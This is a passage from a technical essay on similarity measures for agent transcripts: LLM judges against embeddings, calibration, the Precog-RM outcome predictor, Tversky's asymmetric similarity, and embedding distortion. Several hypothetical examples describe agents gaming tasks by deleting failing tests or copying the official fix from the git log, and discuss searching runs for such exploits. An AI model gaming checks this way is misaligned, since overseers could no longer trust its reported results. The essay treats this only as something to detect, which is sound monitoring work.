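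| Equal probabilities | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1, scoring pairs | 0.624 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4.1, picking the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

Nam and colleagues report that the judge improved on the other methods by 11% for mathematics and 18% for essays. The comparison is a little unfair to embeddings. Suppose the cosine between B and C is 0.9 and the other two cosines are 0.8. The embeddings clearly single out A as the odd one out, but the formula gives A a probability of only 0.9/2.5 = 0.36, close to the 1/3 of a blind guess. So a score near what equal probabilities would get doesn't prove that the embeddings picked the wrong comment.

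But the conversion can't be the whole explanation. Nam and colleagues removed the directions that all the embeddings shared most strongly, which should spread the cosines out, but agreement on mathematics got worse for all 16 encoders. On essays, a different correction helped every encoder, and the best reached 0.415, higher than GPT-4.1 did when it scored pairs. So part of the judge's lead came from asking it the same question as the experts.

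Embeddings were also more sensitive to style than the judges were. When Nam and colleagues rewrote two comments in more formal language without changing their content, the similarity scores from five encoders rose by between 17% and 82%, while those from the two judges changed by 5% or less. The test used only one pair of comments, but the result fits what Frias found about wording.

The judges still fell well short of the experts. On mathematics, GPT-4.1 chose the experts' majority answer in 71% of the triplets that experts found easy and 44% of the difficult ones, though an appendix gives 73% and 35%. Guessing would get a third. Experts might disagree among themselves on some of the triplets it missed. Probably only one expert judged each mathematics triplet, because assigning equal probabilities to the three comments scored 0.650 on every one, which is the value when all the expert answers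 fall on one comment. Nam and colleagues recommend using judges for triage. GPT-4.1 found 87% of the comments that experts most often singled out in mathematics, and 62% in essays.

A small model trained to compare pairs of outputs for a specific task can do better than a general judge. For *NoveltyBench* (2025), a test of how varied models' answers are, researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of outputs as equivalent or not and trained a small language model on them. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on 100 new pairs, beating versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini trained on the same labels. A similar classifier in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) agreed with people 78% of the time and beat prompted GPT-4o and o1-mini. Current models would probably be better judges than any of these, but labelling a thousand pairs takes fairly little work, and the resulting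 measure needs little compute to run.

### What the numbers mean

A similarity measure can rank pairs well and still return misleading numbers. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. People rated a quarter of the pairs at 0.8 or above, but one encoder, e5-base, gave 83% of all pairs a cosine that high. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 for three encoders, but only about 0.2 for e5-base and one other. A rule such as "treat outputs above 0.8 as duplicates" would therefore work tolerably with some encoders and fail badly with others.

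Trained encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts get high cosines. If embeddings pointed in random directions, cosines between unrelated texts would typically differ from 0 by only about 0.04 in 768 dimensions. The training temperature contributes to this crowding. For example, e5-base was trained at a temperature of 0.01. At that value, as in the softmax example above, the loss almost vanishes once the right text's cosine is slightly higher than the others'. Training then does little to push the other texts further away.

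The six encoders did order the pairs well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. Tacheny therefore left the embeddings alone and passed each cosine through an increasing function fitted to human ratings. One such function comes from isotonic regression, which finds the step function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error. The method sorts the rated pairs by cosine, and wherever the rating falls as the cosine rises, it replaces the neighbouring ratings with their average. For example:

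| Cosine | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Calibrated similarity | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Tacheny fitted the functions on 5,749 pairs and tested them on the other 1,379. For e5-base, the average gap between score and human rating fell from 0.354 to 0.013. Among pairs scoring at least 0.8, the share that people also rated at least 0.8 rose from 30% to 86%.

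Calibration leaves the order of scores unchanged, apart from some ties, so it can't fix a wrong order. If "administer the study drug" scores as more similar to "withhold the study drug" than to a faithful restatement, calibration can't reverse that ranking. The calibrated scale also reflects the judgments of the people who gave the ratings. On a second dataset, with different sentences and instructions, calibration raised one encoder's error from 0.041 to 0.107. A developer who wants calibrated scores for agent transcripts would need ratings of agent transcripts.

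Calibration is not always necessary. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025), an earlier work by the same author, used calibrated similarity to follow a model that repeatedly rewrote its own output. The texts settled into a stable cluster under a paraphrasing prompt but not under a negation prompt. Since calibration preserves order, raw cosines would support the same conclusion, provided that the cut-offs were adjusted to match.

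### Precog-RM

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a similarity measure for whole agent runs on outcome labels. Their model, Precog-RM, predicts whether a run will pass or fail by comparing it with a few runs of the same task whose outcomes are known.

Precog-RM starts with an ordinary text encoder that stays frozen (unchanged) during training. The encoder turns each action and each observation (what the environment returned) into a vector of 3,072 numbers. Precog-RM shortens each vector to 128 numbers and passes the sequence through a small two-layer transformer, which updates each vector based on the others. It then averages the results into a single vector, regardless of the run's length.

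Precog-RM then averages the vectors of the known passes to get a pass prototype, and does the same for the fails. The probability that a new run passes comes from a softmax over negative distances:

P(pass) = exp(−d_pass) / [exp(−d_pass) + exp(−d_fail)]

If the new run is at distance 1 from the pass prototype and 2 from the fail prototype, this is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.14) = 0.73. Only the difference between the distances matters, so distances of 5 and 6 give the same answer.

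Training simulates this situation over thousands of episodes. In each one, the algorithm picks a task, builds the prototypes from four passes and four fails, and predicts the outcomes of eight other runs. The loss for each prediction is −log of the probability given to the true outcome. For the run in the example, that is 0.31 if it passed and 1.31 if it failed. Because the task changes between episodes, Precog-RM has to learn features that separate passes from fails across tasks. On a new task, it needs labelled runs to build the prototypes but no further training.

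Gill and colleagues tested it on customer service (τ²-Bench), software function calls (BFCLv3) and medical diagnosis (AgentClinic). They used 50 runs per task from each of three models and kept only tasks with both passing and failing runs. The baselines were simpler classifiers fitted separately to each task. The table shows the AUROC on tasks absent from training, with about 33 labelled runs per task. The best baseline's AUROC is in brackets.

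| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 0.950 (0.928) | 0.930 (0.917) | 0.925 (0.919) |
| BFCLv3 | 0.876 (0.857) | 0.923 (0.926) | 0.873 (0.948) |
| AgentClinic | 0.777 (0.773) | 0.865 (0.849) | 0.781 (0.772) |

The advantage is small with this many labels but grows when labels are scarce. With only two passes and two fails per task, Precog-RM scored 0.903, 0.856 and 0.763 on the three benchmarks. The best baselines scored 0.874, 0.852 and 0.765 with eight of each.

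Precog-RM clearly lost in one condition, GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3, where it scored 0.873 and a baseline that uses pairs of consecutive steps scored 0.948. Gill and colleagues attribute this to the order of the steps. Precog-RM has no information about a step's position, so a run and the same run backwards get the same vector. They tried adding positions, but the AUROC on τ²-Bench fell from 0.906 to 0.814. Shuffling the steps then made almost no difference, so the model still wasn't using their order.

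But order is probably not the main reason for the loss, because a baseline that ignores order scored 0.927 in the same condition, which covers most of the gap. The small training set could have hurt Precog-RM, which had only 36 training tasks from GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3, compared with 82 and 93 from the other two models. The record format could also have hurt it, because the GPT-5-mini records bundled several function calls into one step while the others listed them separately.

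The learned measure transfers fairly well to new models. The average AUROC was 0.795 when the training runs came from a single other model and 0.835 when they came from two, close to the 0.86 or so that Precog-RM reached when the training runs included the tested model. But the measure does not transfer to new kinds of work. After training on BFCLv3 alone, it scored 0.763 on τ²-Bench, whereas the same network with untrained, random weights scored 0.829. Evidently, the features that distinguish success in calling functions are a poor guide to success in customer service.

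The untrained network's score also shows that much of the signal was already in the frozen embeddings. On AgentClinic, some of the signal was missing from the interviews themselves. Gill and colleagues had each model repeat the final diagnosis ten times from its finished interviews. In 17% to 34% of runs, the same interview led to a real mixture of right and wrong answers, which no measure of the interview could have predicted.

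Precog-RM also helped save computation while training another model, Qwen3-8B, by allowing runs to be stopped once their outcome looked clear. One setting cut the computation by 47%. The model trained this way solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after normal training and 20.8% before training. With three repetitions of each kind of training, the difference between 31.9% and 35.0% could be noise.

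Precog-RM is a good measure of whether two runs are heading for the same result, but not of whether they are alike in other ways. If one agent fails by refusing the task and another by deleting the wrong record, both should end up nearer the fail prototype, and the loss has no term that separates them. Likewise, an agent that passes by copying the official fix from the git log should end up near the agents that did the work. A developer looking for cheating among successful runs would therefore do better to start from the frozen embeddings, which at least haven't been trained to group cheats with honest passes. A kernel trained to tell two models' outputs apart for a statistical test is specialised in a similar way.

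## Where similarity breaks the rules of distance

Straight-line distances between embeddings obey the triangle inequality whatever the encoder has learned. A pair scorer or a prompted judge may violate it, because it computes each score separately. People's judgments of similarity also seem to break the rules of distance, so training a measure to follow those rules could make it match people less closely.

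### Tversky's argument

In the 1970s, most psychologists who modelled similarity treated objects as points in a space and dissimilarity as the distance between them. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that this was a mistake. For example, people say North Korea is like China, but rarely that China is like North Korea. When he asked 69 students to choose between the two statements, 66 preferred the first.

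The same asymmetry appears in ratings. In *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati asked two groups of 77 students to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from 1 to 20. The second group saw each pair in reverse order. China's similarity to North Korea averaged 13.1, and North Korea's similarity to China averaged about 14.2. Across all pairs, ratings were 0.42 points higher when the less prominent country came first. The difference was statistically significant, but Tversky and Gati call such effects relatively small and accept that symmetry may be a good first approximation.

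Tversky's alternative represents each object as a set of features. If a has the features A and b has the features B, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features stands out, and the weights θ, α and β depend on the task. Tversky assumed that people asked how similar a is to b focus on a, which makes α larger than β.

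Suppose a student thinks of six features of North Korea and ten of China, five of them shared, and each feature counts as 1. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 0.8×1 − 0.2×5 = 3.2. The similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 0.8×5 − 0.2×1 = 0.8, because China's five unshared features now get the larger weight. If the student is asked how similar the two countries are to each other, neither is the focus, so α = β and the asymmetry disappears.

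Tversky also gives a version that divides the shared features by the shared features plus the weighted distinctive ones. With α = β = 1, this is the Jaccard index. With α = 1 and β = 0, it is the share of a's features that b also has, which can help when searching AI transcripts for a known exploit. If the exploit consists of four commands and a run of 40 commands contains all four, the exploit's similarity to the run is 1, while the run's similarity to the exploit is 0.1. A developer searching for the exploit would want the exploit's similarity to the run.

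Tversky's case against the triangle inequality was weaker, and rested on an example rather than an experiment. He pointed out that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He conceded that ratings can't easily refute the inequality. A rating scale has no fixed zero point, so we can add the same number to every rating. Dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 9 violate the inequality, but adding 7 to each gives 8, 8 and 16, which satisfy it and have the same differences between them.

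Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, ran the experiment with an assumption that does fix the zero. They used a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, in which similarity equals e^(−distance). Adding distances then means multiplying similarities, so the triangle inequality becomes

s(A, C) ≥ s(A, B) × s(B, C)

Yearsley and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of the pairs in 40 triples chosen as likely to break the triangle inequality. For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41% of participants gave ratings that broke it, compared with 25% expected from random ratings. Fourteen of the 40 triples had a rate significantly above 25%. However, the researchers rescaled the ratings so that the lowest, 1 out of 9, became a similarity of 0, which corresponds to an infinite distance. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 therefore count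 as a violation even though they hardly differ. The experiment shows that judgments can break the rule on this scale, but not that they do so on every reasonable one.

### Bias and shifting attention

Defenders of geometric models reply that the underlying similarity may still be symmetric, and that the asymmetry comes from a bias attached to each item. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, sets out a model of this kind, which Holman proposed and Nosofsky later developed. The judged similarity of i to j increases with

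s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j)

where s is symmetric, r(i) is the bias of item i when it comes first, and c(j) is the bias of item j when it comes second.

Tversky's formula turns out to have the same form if the value of a set of features is the sum of their separate values. In that case f(A − B) = f(A) − f(A ∩ B), and the formula becomes

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β) f(A ∩ B) − α f(A) − β f(B)

The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on a single item. The first term is also a kernel. If each object has a vector with one entry for each possible feature, equal to the square root of the feature's value if the object has it and 0 if not, then the inner product of two such vectors is f(A ∩ B). So a geometric model can accommodate Tversky's asymmetries, provided it includes biases.

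Johannesson's own version multiplies a symmetric similarity by the second item's prominence divided by the first's. The ratings for North Korea and China fit a symmetric similarity of 13.65, with China 1.04 times as prominent as North Korea. Any single pair can be fitted this way, so the test is whether a single prominence value for each item fits many pairs. Six people rated all 36 pairs of nine countries in both orders, and the model's average error was 0.043, compared with 0.154 for a symmetric model.

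Tversky tried to rule out the possibility that the bias comes from people preferring to give certain answers. He showed people two letters and asked only whether they were the same. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the fixed comparison letter contained the other one, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the fixed one. A preference for naming particular letters can't explain this difference. Exposure alone may contribute to the bias. In *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli*, participants saw some colours ten times as often as others during an unrelated task, and their similarity ratings became more asymmetric afterwards. The colours had not changed, which fits the bias account, although Tversky also counted familiarity as part of what makes an object stand out.

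Defenders of geometric models reply that triangle violations arise because people attend to different features for different pairs. *On the Affine Structure of Perceptual Space* (Todd, Oomes and colleagues, 2001) describes a hypothetical example from Shepard. On a scale from 1 to 100, people might rate the dissimilarity of "table" and "fable" at 15 because they sound alike, and that of "table" and "chair" at 10 because the objects go together. They might rate "chair" and "fable", which are alike in neither way, at 80, but the triangle inequality allows at most 25. Ratings of sound alone, or of use alone, might satisfy the inequality.

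Yearsley and colleagues object that this explanation is post hoc unless something independent predicts what people will attend to. They raise the same objection to Tversky's adjustable weights, and it is fair for experiments on people. It is easier to answer for a language-model judge, because a developer can specify in the prompt which feature to compare and see whether the violations disappear.

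### Relations between word pairs

Comparing relations gives people more room to shift their attention, because two words can be related in several ways. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, collected about 50 ratings in each order for 500 comparisons between word pairs. The order made a significant difference in 77 comparisons, where chance alone would give about 25. For example, people rated the relations in "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" 4.76 out of 7 for similarity when "angry : smile" came first, and 2.36 when it came second. Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing "angry : smile" first brings to mind what an angry or exhausted person doesn't want to do, while seeing "exhausted : run" first brings to mind that running causes exhaustion.

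They also built 12 triads to violate the triangle inequality. In one, "nurse : patient" resembles "mother : baby" because both involve care, and "mother : baby" resembles "frog : tadpole" because both are parent and young. The average ratings were 5.44 and 5.43 for the two good analogies and 2.99 for the remaining pair. If dissimilarity is 7 minus the rating, the remaining pair's dissimilarity is 4.01, which exceeds the maximum of 1.56 + 1.57 = 3.13 that the triangle inequality allows.

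Two early word encoders, word2vec and GloVe, did not reproduce this pattern. Chen and colleagues represented each relation by the difference between its two word vectors, and the cosines for the bad analogies were not significantly lower than for the good ones. They conclude that better embeddings can't overcome the problem. This is right if the score has to be a distance between fixed vectors, but a developer can also change the function that compares them. *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces* applies a feature-based similarity function to vector embeddings and accounts for the classic violations.

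### Country pairs put to language models

Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, gave Tversky and Gati's 21 country pairs to eight models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4. They asked for a similarity score from 0 to 20 for each pair in both orders, using three wordings and four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). This made 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature.

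To count as human-like, a combination had to give significantly higher scores when the less prominent country came first, and show no significant difference between the two orders when a single prompt asked about both. Uprety and colleagues report that nine combinations met both conditions, but they list only eight: two each for Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and one each for Llama 2 70B and GPT-4. They regard Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 as the human-like models because these gave exactly equal scores when asked about both orders together.

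The evidence for a human-like effect is weak. With 96 tests at the 5% level, about five would be significant by chance, and the smallest p-value among the eight was 0.017. Three of the eight used the wording "how similar are" the two countries, which has no direction, so Tversky's account predicts no asymmetry there. These models are all old, and current ones may behave differently.

The models are still asymmetric. Every model gave some pairs different scores in the two orders, but the significance test could only detect an average shift in the same direction as the human one. If a model scored half the pairs two points higher in one order and the other half two points lower, the average shift would be zero. A developer who used that model to compare transcripts would still get scores that depended on which transcript came first.

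### When the formula is at fault

Some violations come from the formula that turns similarities into dissimilarities. For three vectors in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.71 and the outer pair has a cosine of 0. With 1 − cosine as the dissimilarity, the two short sides are 0.29 each and the long side is 1. The triangle inequality fails because the short sides add up to less than the long one.

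The violation comes from squaring, not from the vectors. For vectors of length 1, 1 − cosine is half the squared straight-line distance, and squared distances can break the triangle inequality even for points on a line. For example, points at 0, 1 and 2 have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4. The square root of 1 − cosine is proportional to the straight-line distance, so it always obeys the inequality. Here the two shorter distances become 0.54 each, and their sum is greater than the third distance, which is 1.

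Other violations remain after this correction. Suppose an agent repairs a payment system in transcript A, deletes failing tests from the same system in B, and deletes failing tests from a game in C. A pair scorer might give A and B a similarity of 0.9 because they share a codebase, and B and C 0.9 because the agents did the same thing. It might give A and C only 0.1 because they share neither the codebase nor the action.

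| Dissimilarity | Vectors at 0°, 45° and 90° | Similarities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − similarity | 0.29 + 0.29 < 1 | 0.1 + 0.1 < 0.9 |
| √(1 − similarity) | 0.54 + 0.54 > 1 | 0.32 + 0.32 < 0.95 |
| Angle | 45° + 45° = 90° | 26° + 26° < 84° |

No three vectors can have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so if A and C each have a cosine of 0.9 with B, they are at most about 52 degrees apart and their cosine is at least 0.62. An encoder that uses cosine similarity must therefore score A and C as more similar than the pair scorer does, or score at least one of them as less similar to B.

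Garcia and Vogiatzis (2017), in *Learning Non-Metric Visual Similarity for Image Retrieval*, give the example of a centaur, which looks like both a person and a horse, although a person doesn't look like a horse. They trained a neural network that takes the vectors of two images and outputs a similarity score that need not obey the rules of distance. It beat cosine similarity and metric learning on most of their image search tests, but some of the gain may come from the network's millions of parameters rather than from dropping the triangle inequality.

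### Testing a scorer

A developer can test a scorer on a few dozen items. Thirty items make 870 ordered pairs and 4,060 triples. The developer should score every pair in both orders, several times each, because a scorer that samples its answers will give varying scores even when the order stays the same.

Suppose four scores average 0.80 for (x, y) and four average 0.70 for (y, x). If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(2/4), or about 0.035. The gap of 0.10 is nearly three times that, so it is probably real. But if order made no difference, about 22 of 435 pairs would still pass a 5% test by chance. A better overall test is to compare the average absolute gap across all pairs with the average after randomly shuffling each pair's eight scores between the two orders.

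The gaps can also show whether item biases explain the asymmetry. Let g(x, y) be the score for (x, y) minus the score for (y, x). If each item simply adds its own bias, the biases cancel around any triple:

g(A, B) + g(B, C) + g(C, A) = 0

Sums that stay far from zero, compared with the repeat noise, mean that the asymmetry depends on the particular pair.

A judge that only picks the closer of two items gives no similarity scores, but its choices can still rule out symmetry. Suppose it judges A closer to B than to C, B closer to C than to A, and C closer to A than to B. If similarity were symmetric, the pair AB would be more similar than AC, AC more than BC, and BC more than AB, which is impossible. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) provides an index of how consistent a whole set of such judgments is with symmetry.

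To test the triangle inequality, the developer averages each pair's scores from the two input orders and converts the averages to dissimilarities with a formula chosen in advance. For each triple, the excess is the largest dissimilarity minus the sum of the other two, and a positive excess is a violation. The size of the violations matters as well as their number. If dissimilarity is 1 − similarity, a triple with similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an excess of 0.7, which is far more serious than an excess of 0.01.

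Noise can also create violations. If B lies exactly halfway between A and C on a line, the true excess is zero, and random errors will make the measured excess positive about half the time. One remedy is to find the violating triples using half of the repeated scores, then measure their excess using the other half, keeping the same pair as the longest side. If the true dissimilarities obey the inequality and the errors average out, the average excess in the second half should be zero or negative. Yearsley and colleagues took a similar precaution by deciding in advance which pair in each triple should be the least alike, because picking the lowest score afterwards would have produced false violations.

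If real violations remain, the developer can ask the scorer about one feature at a time. In the transcript example, asking only about what the agents did should lower the similarity of A and B, and the violation may disappear. If the developer wants a measure that counts both the codebase and the act, the violation results from counting both, and representing the transcripts as points in space will distort at least one of the three comparisons.

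## What is lost when similarities are turned into vectors

The pair scorer's dissimilarities for the three transcripts were 0.1 for A and B, 0.1 for B and C, and 0.9 for A and C. No three points can have these distances between them, but a developer may still want points for k-means or fast search. The developer can calculate the smallest error that using points must introduce.

### Distortion

Suppose a program places items as points, so that two items with dissimilarity d(x, y) end up at distance ρ(x, y). The distortion of this placing is the smallest D for which some scaling factor r satisfies

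r · d(x, y) ≤ ρ(x, y) ≤ D · r · d(x, y)

for every pair. To compute it, divide each new distance by the original dissimilarity, and then divide the largest of these ratios by the smallest. The factor r is there because multiplying every distance by ten loses no information. A distortion of 1 preserves all proportions, while a distortion of 2 means that the placing stretched some pair twice as much as another.

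Bhattacharya, Kar and Pal (2009), in *On Low Distortion Embeddings of Statistical Distance Measures into Low Dimensional Spaces*, proved a simple lower limit on distortion. A dissimilarity obeys the λ-relaxed triangle inequality, for some λ of at most 1, if

d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≥ λ d(x, z)

for all x, y and z. Metrics obey it with λ = 1. For any other finite table of dissimilarities, take the largest λ that works, so that the two sides are equal for some triple. Then no placing in any metric space has a distortion below 1/λ. To see why, scale the placing so that r = 1. For that triple,

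d(x, z) ≤ ρ(x, z) ≤ ρ(x, y) + ρ(y, z) ≤ D [d(x, y) + d(y, z)] = Dλ d(x, z)

The middle step uses the triangle inequality, and the steps before and after it follow from the definition of distortion. Dividing by d(x, z) gives D ≥ 1/λ.

For the three transcripts, λ = 0.2/0.9, so the distortion is at least 4.5. Placing A, B and C on a line at 0, 0.45 and 0.9 gives exactly 4.5. The distance between A and C is then correct, but B, which the scorer rated nearly identical to both, is 0.45 from each. Extra dimensions or a curved space can't reduce the distortion further, because the only property of the space that the proof uses is the triangle inequality.

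Checking only triples can understate the distortion required. Suppose eleven transcripts form a chain, and their dissimilarities are the squared distances between the points 0 to 10 on a line, spaced 1 apart. No triple requires a distortion above 2. But the two ends have a dissimilarity of 100, while the ten steps between them add up to 10, so the same proof applied to the whole chain gives a distortion of at least 10. In general, the least possible distortion is the largest ratio between a dissimilarity and the length of the shortest path between the two items, and replacing every dissimilarity with its shortest path length achieves this minimum.

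Some popular formulas have no upper limit on their distortion. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of the Bhattacharyya distance, which compares two lists of proportions p and q by taking minus the logarithm of their overlap, Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). Suppose one agent run makes 99.99% of its connections to one host and 0.01% to another, a second run does the reverse, and a third splits its connections evenly. The third run is 0.34 from each of the others, but they are 3.91 from each other, so any metric distorts these values by a factor of at least 5.8. The factor grows without limit as the 0.01% shrinks. The square root of 1 minus the overlap avoids this problem because it is proportional to the straight-line distance between the lists of square roots √pᵢ and √qᵢ.

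Low distortion is useful only if the original numbers were right. Learning a measure often means distorting the features deliberately, for example by giving less weight to the length of a run. *Bounded-Distortion Metric Learning* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2015) showed that a learned Mahalanobis distance distorts squared distances by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of its weight matrix. With weights of 1 on failed tool calls and 0.25 on length, that ratio is 4, so unsquared distances change by a factor of up to 2 relative to each other. With a weight of zero on length, the distortion is infinite. Liao and colleagues cap the ratio during training because a measure that can distort the features severely can overfit its examples.

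### A metric that doesn't fit in Euclidean space

Distances that obey the triangle inequality can't always be reproduced exactly in Euclidean space, the ordinary space in which distance is measured along a straight line. Suppose an agent usually calls three tools in order, and runs X, Y and Z each replace a different one of these tools with a new one. By edit distance, each of these runs is 1 from the usual run and 2 from each of the other two. These distances satisfy every axiom of a metric, but no four points in Euclidean space can have them.

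Suppose four items form a star, with a hub at distance 1 from each of X, Y and Z, and those three at distance 2 from each other. No Euclidean space contains four points with these distances. Since X and Y are 2 apart and the hub is 1 from each, the hub must be their midpoint. It must also be the midpoint of X and Z, for the same reason. But then Y and Z are the same point, although they should be 2 apart. *Hilbert Exclusion* (2016), which is about faster search in metric spaces, lists the star among its standard examples and notes that edit distance can't in general be Euclidean.

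Classical multidimensional scaling, which researchers also use to map whole models, detects this problem in a table of any size. *Neuc-MDS* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The method first squares the distances, so the hub's row becomes 0, 1, 1, 1 and the row for X becomes 1, 0, 4, 4. It then double-centres the table by subtracting from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adding the average of the whole table. Finally, it multiplies everything by −½.

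| | Hub | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | −0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| X | 0.0625 | 1.3125 | −0.6875 | −0.6875 |
| Y | 0.0625 | −0.6875 | 1.3125 | −0.6875 |
| Z | 0.0625 | −0.6875 | −0.6875 | 1.3125 |

If the distances were Euclidean, these entries would be inner products of the points' positions, measured from their average. This is because the squared distance between x and y is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y, and double-centring removes the first two terms. The hub's entry with itself would then be a squared length, but it is negative.

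The eigenvalues of the table are 2, 2, 0 and −0.25. In an exact Euclidean placement, each eigenvalue is the sum of the points' squared coordinates along one axis, so none can be negative. A negative eigenvalue therefore rules out an exact placement in any number of dimensions. If no eigenvalue is negative, the coordinates can be computed from the eigenvectors.

The usual remedy is to drop the negative eigenvalues. For the star, this leaves two dimensions, with X, Y and Z at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the hub at its centre. The corners are 2 apart, as they should be, but the hub is 2/√3 (about 1.15) from each corner instead of 1, so the distortion is about 1.15.

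No other Euclidean placing does better. Put the hub at the origin, let x, y and z be the positions of the other runs, and scale the placing so that no distance is smaller than the original. Then

|x − y|² + |x − z|² + |y − z|² = 3(|x|² + |y|² + |z|²) − |x + y + z|²

The left side is at least 3 × 4 = 12. Each of |x|, |y| and |z| is at most D, so the right side is at most 9D². Hence D² ≥ 4/3 and D ≥ 2/√3. The same argument for a star with n leaves gives D ≥ √(2(n − 1)/n), a bound that stays below √2 (about 1.41). A transcript that is close to many unrelated ones therefore adds fairly little distortion by itself, as long as the triangle inequality holds. *Negative type and bi-lipschitz embeddings into Hilbert space* (2023) gives optimal embeddings for a wider family of graphs that includes these stars.

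For other small tables, a developer can calculate the least Euclidean distortion by semidefinite programming, as *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* (2023) notes. The program searches for a matrix of inner products that has no negative eigenvalues and keeps every squared distance between d² and D²d².

Dropping the negative eigenvalues can work badly on other tables. Deng and colleagues proved that the total squared error in the squared distances is at least four times

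(sum of the squares of the dropped eigenvalues) + (square of their sum)

Suppose the eigenvalues are 5, 1, −1 and −1, and the error is the sum of the squares of the dropped eigenvalues plus the square of their sum. Keeping only the 5 gives an error of 3 + 1 = 4. Keeping the 1 as well raises the error to 2 + 4 = 6, because the 1 no longer cancels one of the −1s in the sum. Deng and colleagues call this increase in error with an added dimension the dimensionality paradox. In practice, the error of classical scaling on non-Euclidean data can fall at first and then rise as it uses more dimensions.

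### Guarantees for large collections

Jean Bourgain proved in 1985 that any n items with a metric can be placed in Euclidean space with distortion of at most a constant times log n. At most a constant times log n dimensions are enough, and *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2010) describes this as the best possible result for metrics in general. The proof picks random groups of items and uses an item's distance to the nearest member of each group as one of its coordinates. By the triangle inequality, two items at distance d differ by at most d in any such coordinate.

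The theorem assumes that the table is a metric. A developer with a pair scorer's output would have to repair it first, for example with shortest paths, and in the worst case the distortion from the repair multiplies the distortion from turning the table into vectors. The bound is also a poor guide to the distortion for a particular collection. For 100,000 transcripts, the natural logarithm of the count is 11.5, and vectors that stretched some distances 11 times as much as others would be useless for most purposes. Many tables can be turned into vectors with much less distortion, as the star can.

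The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees far less distortion, but only for points already in Euclidean space. Any n such points, whatever their original number of dimensions, can be placed in *O*(log n / ε²) dimensions with distortion of at most 1 + ε, for any ε between 0 and 1. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, each new coordinate can be a suitably scaled sum of the old ones with random plus and minus signs. The squared length of any given vector is then very likely to stay close to its original value, and with enough coordinates the same holds for the differences between all pairs of points at once.

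The constant makes a difference in practice. A version that Muravya, Bespalov and Vozianova (2026), in *Dimension Thresholds for Relative-Error Representations of Finite Metrics in Pseudo-Euclidean Spaces*, quote keeps every squared distance within a factor of 1 ± η when the number of dimensions is at least

4 ln n / (η²/2 − η³/3)

For a hundred thousand embeddings and η = 0.5, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound is 553 dimensions, which would shorten vectors of 3,072 numbers considerably. For η = 0.1 it is about 9,870, more than the original 3,072. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, has since proved that, up to a constant, the number of dimensions needed in the worst case is the smallest of the original dimension, n − 1 and log(2 + ε²n)/ε². With ε = 0.1, this replaces log 100,000 = 11.5 with log 1,002 = 6.9, a modest saving for this collection.

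The lemma is therefore useful for compressing an encoder's vectors, which are already points in Euclidean space. It can't be applied to the star or the pair scorer's triple until they have been turned into such points, and any distortion from that step occurs before the compression.

### How many dimensions an encoder needs

A search system often only has to score relevant items above irrelevant ones, which doesn't require accurate distances. But some queries may need any of a great many combinations of items. Relevance can be written as a table with a row for each query and a column for each item, with +1 where the item is relevant and −1 where it isn't. The table's sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which query and item vectors can have inner products with the same signs as its entries. Weller and colleagues, who gave the earlier lower bound for encoders, also proved that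 the smallest number of dimensions needed to rank every relevant item above every irrelevant one for each query is either the sign rank or one less.

Sign rank can be surprisingly small. Suppose every query has exactly two relevant items, and number the items 1, 2, 3 and so on. Give item t the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). For a query whose relevant items are 3 and 7, use the coefficients of the polynomial

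0.5 − (t − 3)²(t − 7)²

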